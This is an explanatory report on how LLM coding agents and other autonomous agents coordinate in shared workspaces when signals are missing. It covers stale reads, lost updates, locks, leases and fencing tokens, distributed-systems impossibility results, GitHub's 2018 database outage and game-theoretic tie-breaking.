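# What autonomous agents should do in a shared workspace when coordination signals are missing

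## Sharing a workspace without knowing what the others are doing

A shared workspace is any state that several agents can read and change, such as a code repository, a database, a cluster of servers or a road junction. An agent is anything that acts on its own towards a goal, such as a robot, a driverless car or a program built around a large language model (LLM). Much of the recent research concerns coding agents, which are LLM programs that read files, write code and run commands with little supervision. People often run several at once on one project to finish sooner, so each agent's work depends on things the others may be changing.

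A coordination signal is any information about what another agent is doing or intends to do. Messages, task lists and traffic lights are all signals. Agents can use good signals to take turns or divide the work. An agent's default is the rule it follows when signals are missing.

### Four ways to lack a signal

Often nobody set up a coordination signal. Khan (2026) points out in *S-Bus* that three common frameworks for building multi-agent systems (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) have no rule about which agent may write to a piece of shared text. Khan let four agents write to one shared entry, with the system keeping the last write, and at least one write silently replaced another in all 20 trials.

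In other cases, a signal exists but doesn't arrive. A traffic light loses power, a network drops a message, or an agent crashes before announcing that it has finished. The other agents receive nothing, so they can't tell whether the sender is still working, has finished or has crashed.

A signal can also be stale, meaning that it was true when the agent read it but someone has since changed the facts. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) documents this in the written instructions that large projects keep for their agents. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the web library React, an instruction file still described the dashboard as a React 18 project for 13 days. In the repository of OpenAI's Codex CLI, a file contained for 24 days an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed. Stale information is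 arguably worse than no information, since an agent that already has an answer has less reason to check.

Finally, an agent may not know that others share its workspace. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes. Each prompt described the store as the agent's own, but all four agents shared it, and two of them each held half of a calculation that neither could finish alone. When the prompt included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running gpt-6-astra read one another's notes in all 50 runs. Without those words, they did so in 1 of 50. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got the same two numbers. The difference arose because every agent looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and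 without the reminder almost none looked again. Other models behaved differently, and some never wrote a note, so the exact figures apply only to one model on a toy task.

### Yield, proceed or escalate

An agent with no coordination signal has three basic options: yield, proceed, or escalate by asking a person or a supervising agent.

Yielding fails when every agent does it. In a deadlock, each agent in a group waits for another in the group, so none can move. Agent A might hold the file that B needs while B holds the file that A needs. In a livelock, the agents stay busy but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against livelock. The system rejects an edit if the files it was based on have changed, so two agents could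 in principle keep invalidating each other's edits indefinitely. After each rejection, the system therefore briefly reserves the file for the agent whose edit was rejected.

An agent that proceeds risks making conflicting changes. The simplest kind is the lost update, in which an agent working from an older copy silently overwrites another agent's work. A lost update happened by accident in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, when two agents with separate problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term" and the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The first agent read back 77, decided it was incorrect and submitted 52, which it could do only because it still had its own working.

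Escalating protects the workspace but takes up the time of whoever answers. A person can carefully settle a few questions an hour, but not a few hundred. The agent also has to wait for its answer, so when answers are slow, escalating has much the same effect as yielding.

### How agents share code

Most shared code lives in Git, a program that records a project's history. A repository contains the project and its history. An agent edits files in its working directory, which Git's glossary calls the working tree. A commit saves a snapshot of the project, and a branch is a line of development made up of successive commits. Merging brings the changes on one branch into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request proposes a merge so that others can first discuss the change and run automated tests on it. One repository can have several worktrees, each with its own working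 directory, so two agents can edit the same file without changing each other's copy.

A merge starts from two versions of a text and their common ancestor, which *Merge-Bench* (2026) labels left, right and base. Git combines edits that don't overlap. If both versions changed the same part, there is a textual conflict that Git cannot resolve automatically, so someone has to choose.

A semantic conflict occurs when two changes work separately but fail together, and a text merge doesn't detect it. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) describes a typical case: one developer changes what a function expects from its callers while another, some lines away, adds a call written the old way. Because the edits are in different places, the merge tool combines them without reporting a conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes merged code that won't build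 from merged code that builds but misbehaves, but "semantic conflict" covers both because a text merge catches neither. That paper counts only textual conflicts because they are easier to reproduce, so its figures on how often deployed agents collide leave out semantic conflicts.

Three older techniques from databases and operating systems limit the damage.

- A lock keeps others from using a resource until the holder releases it. Because a crashed holder may never do so, some systems use a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time.
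- Under optimistic concurrency control, agents work without locks, and the system checks before saving that nothing the agent read has changed. If something has, the agent redoes the work.
- Isolation gives each agent its own copy of the workspace, such as a separate worktree, and combines the copies later. Agents can't disturb each other while they work, but any conflict is still there at the merge.

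### A function changes its name

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concurrency control for multi-agent systems, illustrates most of the problem with a small example.

1. Agent A reads utils.py, a file of helper functions, and finds one named f_A.
2. A begins writing main.py, which will import and call f_A. This takes minutes of inference, the computation by which a model produces its output.
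3. Meanwhile agent B tidies up utils.py and renames the function func_A.
4. A finishes and saves main.py, which still calls f_A.
5. Someone runs the program and it stops. The slides for *Position* show the message: "ImportError: cannot import name 'f_A' from 'utils'".

Neither agent made a mistake, given what it had read. In database theory, a concurrent run is called serializable, and counts as correct, if its outcome matches some order in which the agents could have worked one at a time. The broken program matches neither order, because if B had gone first, A would have read the new name, and if A had gone first, B could have found the call in main.py and changed that too.

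Separate worktrees would not have saved it. A changed only main.py and B changed only utils.py, so the merge is clean and the error appears when the code runs. A lock on utils.py would have worked, at the price of making B wait until A had finished writing. Optimistic control works only if the check covers the files A read as well as the file A is saving. Liu and colleagues write that condition down precisely. Each file g carries a version number, which goes up by one with every change, and an agent may save only if

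v_read(g) = v_now(g) for every file g that it has read.

In the example, utils.py is one version newer than when A read it, so the system rejects A's save of main.py and lists utils.py as out of date. Liu and colleagues call this a stale dependency. If main.py had changed instead, they would call it a direct conflict.

The same race can happen between ordinary programs, but it is much less likely, and the reason is time. Yang and colleagues note that a simple tool action takes milliseconds while the inference before it takes seconds or minutes. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose others change a given file once an hour on average, at random moments. The chance of a change within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t). For a program that reads and writes within 50 milliseconds, that comes to about 1 in 72,000. For an agent that takes five minutes it is about 8%, and if the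 agent has read 20 such files, the chance that at least one has changed is about 81%. (Most of those changes would have nothing to do with the agent's task, so this is the chance of a stale read and not of a broken program.)

According to *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whatever an agent reads goes into its context, the running text the model works from, and stays there as a fixed premise. If the value later changes, the agent keeps treating the old one as current until it reads again or something notifies it of the change.

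Lyu and colleagues also recorded a real case on a live cluster running Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. A bad update had left three services on a faulty version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair all of them, while agent B had to set up a trial copy of one. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the service's version number before A repaired the service. About eight seconds in, A had fixed its three services and B had made a copy that ran the faulty version. Both agents reported success, and no alarm went off because the copy was not yet receiving traffic.

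The two agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule dividing up who may write where would not have helped. A saw the new copy in its closing check but judged it to be outside the incident it had been asked to fix. A might well have caught the error then by asking B or a person.

### Coordination failures as concurrency faults

Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that many failures blamed on poor communication are really faults of this kind, and that database engineers have studied these faults for decades. They work through four of them.

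| How it looks | What happened | The fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents work from different assumptions | A writes code for the server addresses in a configuration file, and B changes the addresses meanwhile | Stale read |
| Someone's work vanishes | A speeds up one function and B fixes another; both started from the same copy of the file, and the later save erases the earlier | Lost update |
| An agent ignores a correction | A announces a plan and B corrects it, but C starts on the original before the correction arrives | Stale correction, which is a stale read of a message |
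| Messages and events don't match | In a game world, an agent acts on a message about a situation that another agent has already changed | Action–message mismatch |

The diagnosis changes the remedy, because more communication between agents fixes a stale read only if word of the change arrives before the agent writes. Still, this is a position paper, and its numbers come from other people's benchmarks. It cites Silo-Bench, where 37.2% of agents submitted too early, and attributes this to missing synchronization. That may be right, but an agent can also submit early because it misjudged its own task, and the paper has no experiment that separates the two causes. The paper limits its claim to agents that read or change shared state during long inference.

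They also answer the objection that capable enough models will sort out conflicts on their own, arguing that as agents multiply, the probability of a conflict approaches certainty however good each model is. This seems correct about how often conflicts arise, but less so about how much harm they do. In tests of Lyu and colleagues' system, which notified agents of changes made by others, even a cheap model erred in only 5% of trials when judging whether a change mattered. This suggests that models handle conflicts fairly well when they are told about them, and that undetected conflicts are the harder problem.

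### Why a default matters even with a protocol

Designers should install a proper protocol, but they still need to worry about defaults. Every protocol in use has situations it doesn't cover, and in those the agent falls back on its default.

Take the common rule that each agent keeps to its own files. If the rule is only an instruction, agents break it: Liu and colleagues found that they did so frequently, and silently overwrote each other's work. Even perfect obedience leaves a hole. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined textual conflicts between pull requests and found that 47.3% of those in its sample arose although the two authors had changed entirely different files. The merge compares whole branches with their common ancestor, so it also takes in changes that a branch picked up from elsewhere. (The sample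 was a stratified one, so this is not a rate for projects in general.)

Worktrees also isolate agents only partly. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, warns that all worktrees of a repository share its underlying Git data. On most systems, if a user lets an agent in one worktree run a command without asking again, that permission applies in every worktree of the repository.

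Staleness checks have the same problem because they can compare only the information available to them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two agents that start from the same commit and make different uncommitted edits. A check that compares commits detects no difference between them and can accept information that is out of date for both. Khan's system monitors what agents fetch over the network and rejects writes based on old versions, but within a single step it could observe only 26.1% of the reads in its main test. Counting everything an agent had fetched earlier in the session raised the coverage, though Khan puts the ceiling below 70%. If the system missed the read behind a write, it has nothing to compare and accepts the write unless the agent decides to read the source again.

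## Theory: what can be inferred from another agent's silence

Suppose agent A asks agent B to stay out of a file for an hour and gets no reply. The request may never have reached B, B may have agreed but the reply got lost, B may still be processing the request, or B may have crashed. A can't tell these cases apart from the silence alone. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and communicate by messages, have worked on this problem since the 1970s and have proved limits on what A can learn by waiting or asking again.

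### Two generals and one messenger

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the coordinated attack problem to show what messages can and can't achieve. In this problem, two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley, with the enemy below. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured.

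General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some number did, and take the smallest such number. It can't be zero, because B would never have heard of the plan. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must then attack without receiving it. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. In Halpern and Moses's version of the story, the messenger gets through every time, but the generals still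 can't attack, because a message could have been lost.

What the generals lack is common knowledge. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ". Then φ is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ EEφ ∧ EEEφ ∧ …

Each delivered message adds at most one level to this endless stack. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires all the levels. They also prove that if messages can fail to arrive, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them.

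Coding agents face the same problem when two changes have to go live together, such as a new server interface in one repository and the app that calls it in another. If the agents' only link can drop messages, no exchange can guarantee that both changes go live or neither does, but the agents can make a mismatch unlikely. Suppose each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost. Agent A can send five copies and then go ahead, while agent B goes ahead if any copy arrives. A has to commit without hearing back, but its change goes live alone only about once in 100,000 attempts.

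The theorem also doesn't rule out common knowledge that the agents had before they started. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all learned it beforehand. A default built into every agent works the same way. Generals who had agreed the previous day to attack at dawn would have needed no messenger. This is probably the best theoretical argument for choosing defaults carefully, though it depends on every agent having the same rule and following it.

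A shared file doesn't give LLM agents common knowledge of its contents, the way a common memory does for processors whose knowledge comes directly from it. Each agent works from what it has copied into its context, and agents copy at different times, so one agent can't be sure what another has read.

### Agreement when one participant may have stopped

The generals' problem came from an unreliable channel. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson assumed instead that every message arrives correctly and exactly once, though possibly after a very long delay. The only fault they allowed was that one process (one running program) might stop without warning. They proved that "no consensus protocol is totally correct in spite of one fault."

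- In a consensus protocol, two or more processes each start with a 0 or a 1, exchange messages and follow deterministic rules. A process decides by settling permanently on 0 or 1.
- A protocol is partially correct if no two processes ever decide differently and both answers are possible. (This excludes the trivial protocol that always picks 0.)
- It is totally correct in spite of one fault if, in addition, some process decides in every run where at most one process stops and the others eventually receive all their messages.

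The processes have no synchronized clocks and no way to detect that a process has stopped, so a stopped process looks the same as a very slow one. The proof uses this fact repeatedly. A state of the system is called open if both answers are still possible.

1. Some starting state is open. If none were, the starting values alone would fix the answer. There would then be two starting states that differ in just one process's value but lead to different answers. Let that process stay silent. The others see the same thing in both cases, so they decide the same way, which is a contradiction.
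2. From an open state, the system can always deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and still be open. Otherwise there would be a point at which the answer depended on a step by a single process. If that process then fell silent, the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step.
3. Repeating the second move forever gives a run in which every process keeps working, every message arrives, and nobody ever decides.

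In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch stress that a protocol that never gives a wrong answer can run forever even when no process has failed, because it has to allow for a failure.

The theorem still allows protocols that never produce conflicting decisions but may never finish. It doesn't cover protocols that use clocks, or ones that use random choices and finish with probability 1. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that works when some processes are dead from the start, as long as a majority are alive and none dies later. Gilbert and Lynch explain that consensus is also possible if the network's delays eventually settle down for long enough and fewer than half the servers crash. Most practical systems rely on delays settling down in this way.

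*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a blog post by a verification researcher, applies the theorem to teams of coding agents. The assumptions fit fairly well, because a message to an agent waits until the agent finishes reasoning or its current tool returns, and an agent can hang forever on a command. The post concludes that no such team, however capable, can guarantee both correct software and eventual agreement. That goes too far, because coding agents have clocks and can use timeouts. But the post is right that greater intelligence doesn't help an agent tell from silence alone whether another agent is slow or dead.

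LLM agents can also fail to agree when the theory makes agreement easy. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number and asked the group to agree on one of those numbers. Messages arrived reliably in fixed rounds. With no hostile agents present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and most failed runs ran out of rounds. Groups of 4 succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%. Giving the agents a rule in advance, such as "everyone takes the lowest number from the first round", would have worked every time. Both models were small, and the larger succeeded far more often (67.4% against 15.8%), so the rates probably don't carry over to current models.

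### How long to wait before giving up

In 1996, Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* proposed a practical workaround in which each process has a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong, it can change, and two processes can have different lists.

A failure detector needs only two properties to make consensus possible, provided that a majority of processes keep running. The first is completeness, which means that after some time, each crashed process is permanently suspected by at least one working process. The second is accuracy, which means that after some time, there is at least one working process that no working process suspects. A detector can have both properties while wrongly suspecting nearly every working process. If it lacks either one, the processes may never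 decide, but they still won't decide differently from one another.

Failure detectors usually use a timeout. Every process regularly sends an "I'm alive" message. If A receives nothing from B for a set time, A adds B to its list of suspects. If a message from B then arrives, A removes B from the list and waits longer next time.

A short timeout causes slow agents to be mistaken for crashed ones, while a long one wastes time when an agent really has crashed. For example, suppose an agent signals that it is still running only between bouts of thinking, and a task takes 30 bouts whose lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes.

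| Timeout | Chance of at least one false alarm during the task | Wait after a real crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 92% | up to 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 18% | up to 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 0.1% | up to 20 minutes |

Real agents sometimes get stuck in a long test run, so these false-alarm rates are probably too low for the longer timeouts.

The right timeout depends on what happens to a process suspected of having crashed. In Chandra and Toueg's approach, a suspected process can keep participating, so a mistaken suspicion only causes delay. They contrast this with Isis, a toolkit that expelled suspected processes and in effect forced them to crash. Because each mistake removed a working process, Isis needed timeouts close to the worst-case delay, and the version they describe used more than 10 seconds. Their own approach allowed timeouts close to the average delay. For coding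 agents, this suggests that agent A can look into agent B's silence quite early but should wait much longer before deleting B's branch or taking over its task.

*Multi-agentic Software Development* suggests letting agents check whether a colleague's process is still running, which is faster than waiting. The post notes that a running process is weak evidence of progress, because the agent may be stuck in an endless command or have strayed from its task.

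The absence of complaints also does not mean that nothing has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study of 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Of the failures, 21% gave no immediate signal. Under these faults, teams with a flat structure still succeeded at 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies. The flat teams did better because the evidence could reach an agent by another route.

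### Answer from old data or refuse

Sometimes a failure splits a network into groups that can't reach each other, which engineers call a partition. A server that is cut off still gets requests and has to do something with them.

Gilbert and Lynch explain the limit known as the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. For example, a service might store a value on several servers and let clients read or change it through any of them. If messages between the servers can be lost, the service can't guarantee both that it will behave as though there were a single up-to-date copy and that it will answer every request.

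The proof is another argument from silence. Server 1 is cut off from server 2, and a client has just saved a new value on server 1. Another client asks server 2 for the value. Server 2 has received nothing, and would have received nothing whatever the first client had saved. However long it waits, it must either answer and risk returning the wrong value, or never answer.

In this report's terms, the server yields if it refuses and proceeds if it answers. Waiting only postpones the choice. A supervisor who relies on the same broken link has no more information than the server, so escalating helps only if the supervisor can check both sides another way, such as by telephoning the other data center.

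Gilbert and Lynch show that when message delays have no upper limit, servers cannot keep answering during partitions and still be strictly correct the rest of the time. A server that answers whenever it appears to be cut off will sometimes answer wrongly when the network is only slow.

Designers can still choose differently for different parts of a system. During an outage, an agent could read slightly old documentation but refuse to change the customer database.

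Coding agents in separate worktrees are deliberately partitioned from each other. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes two instances of Claude Code in separate worktrees that each had to add a migration, a numbered file that changes the structure of a database. Both created number 267, with different contents, because each relied on outdated information about which numbers were free. The second file silently overwrote the first. Meiklejohn thinks the parallels with distributed systems are strong but is unsure how well the old remedies will work for agents that lose context and make things up.

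### Leases and late writes

A lease frees a resource whose holder has crashed or forgotten to release it. But, like any timeout, a lease can expire while the holder is still working.

Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes the danger and a remedy called a fencing token. The lock service gives out a number with each lease, and the number goes up every time. Every request to the store, meaning the file system or database that holds the data, must include the number. Kleppmann's example involves an ordinary program that freezes for a while. With an agent that thinks for too long, it might go like this:

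| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0:00 | A takes a five-minute lease on a file, with token 33, reads the file and starts thinking |
| 5:00 | The lease expires while A is still thinking |
| 5:10 | B takes the lease, with token 34, and reads the file |
| 7:00 | B writes with token 34, and the store records that number |
| 8:00 | A finishes and writes with token 33; the store has already seen 34, so it rejects the write |

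A store that doesn't check tokens, such as an ordinary file system, accepts A's write at 8:00, and B's work disappears. This lost update happens even though the lock service worked correctly and both agents took the lock as instructed.

The check has to happen where the data is stored. If A checks the clock before writing, A can still stall before it writes, or the network can delay the write. Kleppmann cites an earlier incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

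A's write can still be lost if only writes carry tokens. Suppose A writes at 6:00, after B has read the file but before B has written anything. The store hasn't yet received token 34, so it accepts A's write, and B unknowingly overwrites it at 7:00. Kleppmann's advice to use tokens on all accesses under the lock prevents this, because the store would have received 34 with B's read and would reject A's write.

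Fencing keeps the data safe, but A still loses eight minutes of work. If A's tasks regularly outlast the lease, A may never finish one. A long enough lease would avoid this, but Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent that holds its locks for a whole task blocks every other agent that needs any of the same data. Kleppmann recommends that designers first ask what the lock is for. If it only prevents duplicated effort, an occasional failure costs a little money and a simple lock will do. If a failure would corrupt data, the store has to enforce the tokens.

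### GitHub's database failure of October 2018

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes in detail how much disruption an automatic decision to proceed can cause. At 22:52 UTC on October 21, maintenance on faulty optical equipment cut the link between the company's network hub on the US East Coast and its main data center there. The link came back after 43 seconds, but the service took 24 hours and 11 minutes to recover.

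GitHub kept information such as issues and pull requests in groups of database servers. Each group had one primary server, which took all the writes and copied them to the others. A program called Orchestrator watched the groups and chose new primaries when needed. Its nodes ran in several places and used Raft, a standard consensus protocol, to agree. When the link failed, the nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority without the main data center. They began to make West Coast servers the new primaries, and once the link was back, GitHub's applications sent their writes there.

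The consensus protocol worked as designed, but the data had already diverged. The East Coast servers held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups. The West Coast servers then took in nearly 40 minutes of new writes. Engineers couldn't simply switch back, because each side now had writes that the other lacked.

GitHub could have restored the service sooner by discarding the West Coast writes, but it kept them because it said the confidentiality and integrity of users' data was its highest priority. That made the site unusable for many people, since most database calls from applications in the East now had to cross the country. Engineers also paused webhooks, which send automatic notifications, and the building of GitHub Pages websites, to avoid endangering data that users had already sent. They then restored the East Coast databases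 from backups, which took hours because some held terabytes of data, and waited for them to catch up with the West.

By the end, more than five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds were waiting. The system had dropped about 200,000 of the events because they passed an internal time limit, which engineers extended once they noticed. GitHub reported that no user data was lost, although staff were still reconciling the unmatched East Coast writes by hand when it published the analysis.

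Orchestrator had worked as configured. The main data center was unreachable, and if it had burned down, quickly moving the primaries west would have been the right response. A timeout of a few minutes would have avoided this incident, but it would also have added a few minutes of outage to every real disaster. GitHub's first listed remedy was instead to stop Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions. The company explained that choosing a new primary within a region is generally safe, but its applications couldn't cope with the sudden cross-country delay. With this change, Orchestrator would yield by default when a whole region went silent, where before it had proceeded.

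## Theory: ties between identical agents

A default that every agent shares can stand in for a missing message, but two agents in the same position that follow the same rule will do the same thing, even when they need to act differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) cites a video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers, who soon take the gap, but here it left both cars stuck. If both had always proceeded instead, they would have met in the middle. Coding agents are prone to the same problem because people often run several copies of one model with nearly the same instructions.

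### The dining philosophers

In 1965 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set an exam question about computers competing for tape drives, which became the dining philosophers problem. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. A hungry philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat but can pick up only one at a time. For coding agents, a fork might be the lock on a file, and a meal might be a change that needs two files. (Researchers now test language models on this problem too, as a later section describes.)

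Suppose every philosopher picks up the left fork, holds it until the right fork is free, eats, and then puts both down. If they all get hungry at the same time, each picks up the left fork and waits forever for the right one, which a neighbor is holding. This situation, in which nobody can eat and nobody lets go, is called a deadlock. Putting the left fork down and trying again a minute later doesn't help if they all do it at the same time, because they then pick up and put down their left forks forever, which is called a livelock.

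Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no cleverer rule of this kind can work. Their theorem covers rules with three properties:

- The rule is deterministic, so it makes no random choices.
- It is symmetric, so all the philosophers run the same program and everything starts in the same state.
- It is fully distributed, so there is no coordinator or central memory, and neighbors share only what lies between them.

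In the proof, a scheduler goes around the table and lets each philosopher take one small step per round. If all the philosophers are in the same situation before a round, they all take the same step, so their situations still match afterwards. If one philosopher held two forks at the end of a round, then all of them would. That would take twice as many forks as there are, so nobody ever eats.

Real agents seldom act in lockstep, and small differences in timing usually break the tie. The theorem means only that a designer can't count on this. Any solution has to give up at least one of the three properties.

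### Letting chance decide

Lehmann and Rabin's own solution gives up determinism. A hungry philosopher does the following:

1. Flip a fair coin to choose the left or right fork.
2. Wait until that fork is free and pick it up.
3. If the other fork is free, take it and eat. If not, put the first fork down and go back to step 1.

The chance of a permanent deadlock is zero, even if an adversary who has seen every past coin flip decides who moves next. Eventually, two neighbors' flips tell each to start with the fork farther from the other, so the fork between them is the second one each needs. If nobody ate, this would keep happening, each time with at least a 50% chance that one of the two would soon eat.

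PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* gives a time bound that Lynch, Saias and Segala proved. If a hungry philosopher never waits more than one unit of time to take a step, there is at least a 1 in 8 chance that someone eats within 13 units. The same bound applies after each failure, so the average wait until someone eats is at most 8 × 13 = 104 units.

An adversary can still starve all but one philosopher. Lehmann and Rabin therefore added a "courteous" version, in which philosophers signal when they are hungry and each pair of neighbors records which of them ate last. A philosopher leaves a fork alone if the neighbor who shares it is hungry and has gone longer without a meal. In this version, every hungry philosopher eventually eats, with probability 1.

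Both versions were designed for a ring. In *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) showed that they fail when the philosophers and forks can have any layout, and proposed giving the forks random priorities instead. The general case matters for code because many agents may want the same file.

### Other ways to break the tie

Another remedy is to number the forks and have everyone pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. With five forks, the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 starts with fork 1, on the opposite side from everyone else. Deadlock is impossible because the philosopher holding the highest-numbered fork in use is never blocked. If that philosopher still needs another fork, it has a higher number, so nobody is holding it.

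Coding agents could do the same by locking files in alphabetical order. But an agent often finds out which files it needs only as it works. If it has locked utils.py and then finds it also needs config.py, it has to release utils.py, lock both in order, and check whether utils.py has changed in the meantime.

Having just one philosopher behave differently also prevents deadlock. If one starts with the right fork while the rest start with the left, that philosopher and the neighbor on the right both want the same fork first. One of them has to wait without holding a fork, so the philosophers can't all be waiting for each other in a circle. With coding agents, this might mean giving one agent different instructions, and someone then has to choose that agent and replace it if it crashes. St. Olaf College's *Solutions to the Dining Philosopher problem* describes a more drastic option, in which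 an outside waiter controls access to the forks. This amounts to always escalating, and all meals stop if the waiter stops working.

Priority rules settle a tie by comparing the agents. The agent with the lower identification number might go first, or the one that started its task earlier. Right-of-way rules settle ties between vehicles. Under fixed numbers, the agent with the highest number may never get a turn. Priority by age avoids this if each agent keeps its original starting time when it retries, because a waiting agent eventually becomes the oldest. Both rules require each agent to know the other's number or starting time, and a low-priority agent still needs a timeout in case the agent ahead of it has crashed.

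Finally, agents can go ahead, detect collisions and retry after a random wait. Early Ethernet networks, in which many computers shared one cable, used a version of this called exponential backoff. After the nth collision in a row, each computer waited a random number of time slots between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1. The range stopped growing after ten collisions, and the computer gave up after 16 attempts. For two computers, the chance of colliding again is 1/2 after the first collision, 1/4 after the second and 1/8 after the third, so the chance that all three retries fail is 1 in 64. With many computers, doubling the range spreads out their retries without any computer needing a count of the others.

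Backoff works only if the agents notice the collision, and a semantic conflict can go unnoticed for days. The slots also have to be about as long as the action, so an agent making a five-minute edit could wait up to 35 minutes after its third collision. Agents would do better to use backoff for claiming a lock, which takes a fraction of a second, and to make the edit while holding it. The random number should come from a proper generator, because copies of a model that make up their own may well pick the same one.

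### A two-agent game

A small game shows how much a shared rule is worth. Two agents each choose whether to go or wait, without seeing the other's choice. An agent that goes alone gains 1, and an agent that waits gets 0. If both go, each loses 4.

| | B waits | B goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| **A goes** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets −4, B gets −4 |

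Suppose B goes with probability p. If A goes, its expected gain is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p.

If A waits, it gets 0, so it prefers to go when p is below 0.2 and to wait when p is above 0.2. If both agents go with probability 0.2, neither can do better by changing its own behavior. This is the game's only symmetric Nash equilibrium. Both agents wait 0.8² = 64% of the time, exactly one goes 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and they collide 0.2² = 4% of the time. The expected total is 0.32 × 1 − 0.04 × 8 = 0, so the agents do no better than if both always waited.

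They can do slightly better by maximizing the joint total, which is

2p(1 − p) − 8p² = 2p − 10p².

The total peaks at 0.10 when p = 0.1, where its slope, 2 − 20p, is zero. This probability is half the equilibrium one because a self-interested agent ignores the 4 that its partner loses in a collision.

| Rule for both agents | Both wait | One goes | Both go | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
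| Always wait | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always go | 0% | 0% | 100% | −8 |
| Go with probability 0.2 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0 |
| Go with probability 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.10 |
| Lower number goes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

If each agent loses c in a collision, the best random rule is worth 1/(2(1 + c)), while the priority rule is worth 1 for any c. The priority rule is therefore worth ten times as much when c = 4, and the gap widens as c grows.

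Randomizing looks better if the agents can try again whenever both have waited. With p = 0.1, someone goes after about five rounds on average, and the expected total rises to 0.53. With p = 0.01, it rises to 0.95, but the agents wait about 50 rounds. So randomizing is a good substitute for a priority rule when rounds are short and use few resources, as when agents are only claiming a lock.

The same approach is less precise with more agents. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers N agents that want a resource with room for C of them, where each agent independently tries to use it with probability C/N. With ten agents and room for one, exactly one agent tries 39% of the time, and two or more try 26% of the time. Agents that reason alike from the same history can do worse, because their choices are correlated.

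Language models differ in how they play such games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communicating. Each copy was told that its partner was the same model. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from a symmetric equilibrium and −1 is the worst joint outcome, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently, because their copies mostly made the same choice. Two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. Sinishaw and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was due to ability and how much to the way the providers run the models.

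### Conventions without talking

People often settle on a shared rule without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station. He called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoff. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how such solutions last. People keep driving on the right because they expect others to, although the left would work as well.

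Two agents can break a tie if both find the same rule obvious, such as "the lower number goes first", and the rule gives them different actions. It doesn't help for both to find the same action obvious, because they need to act differently.

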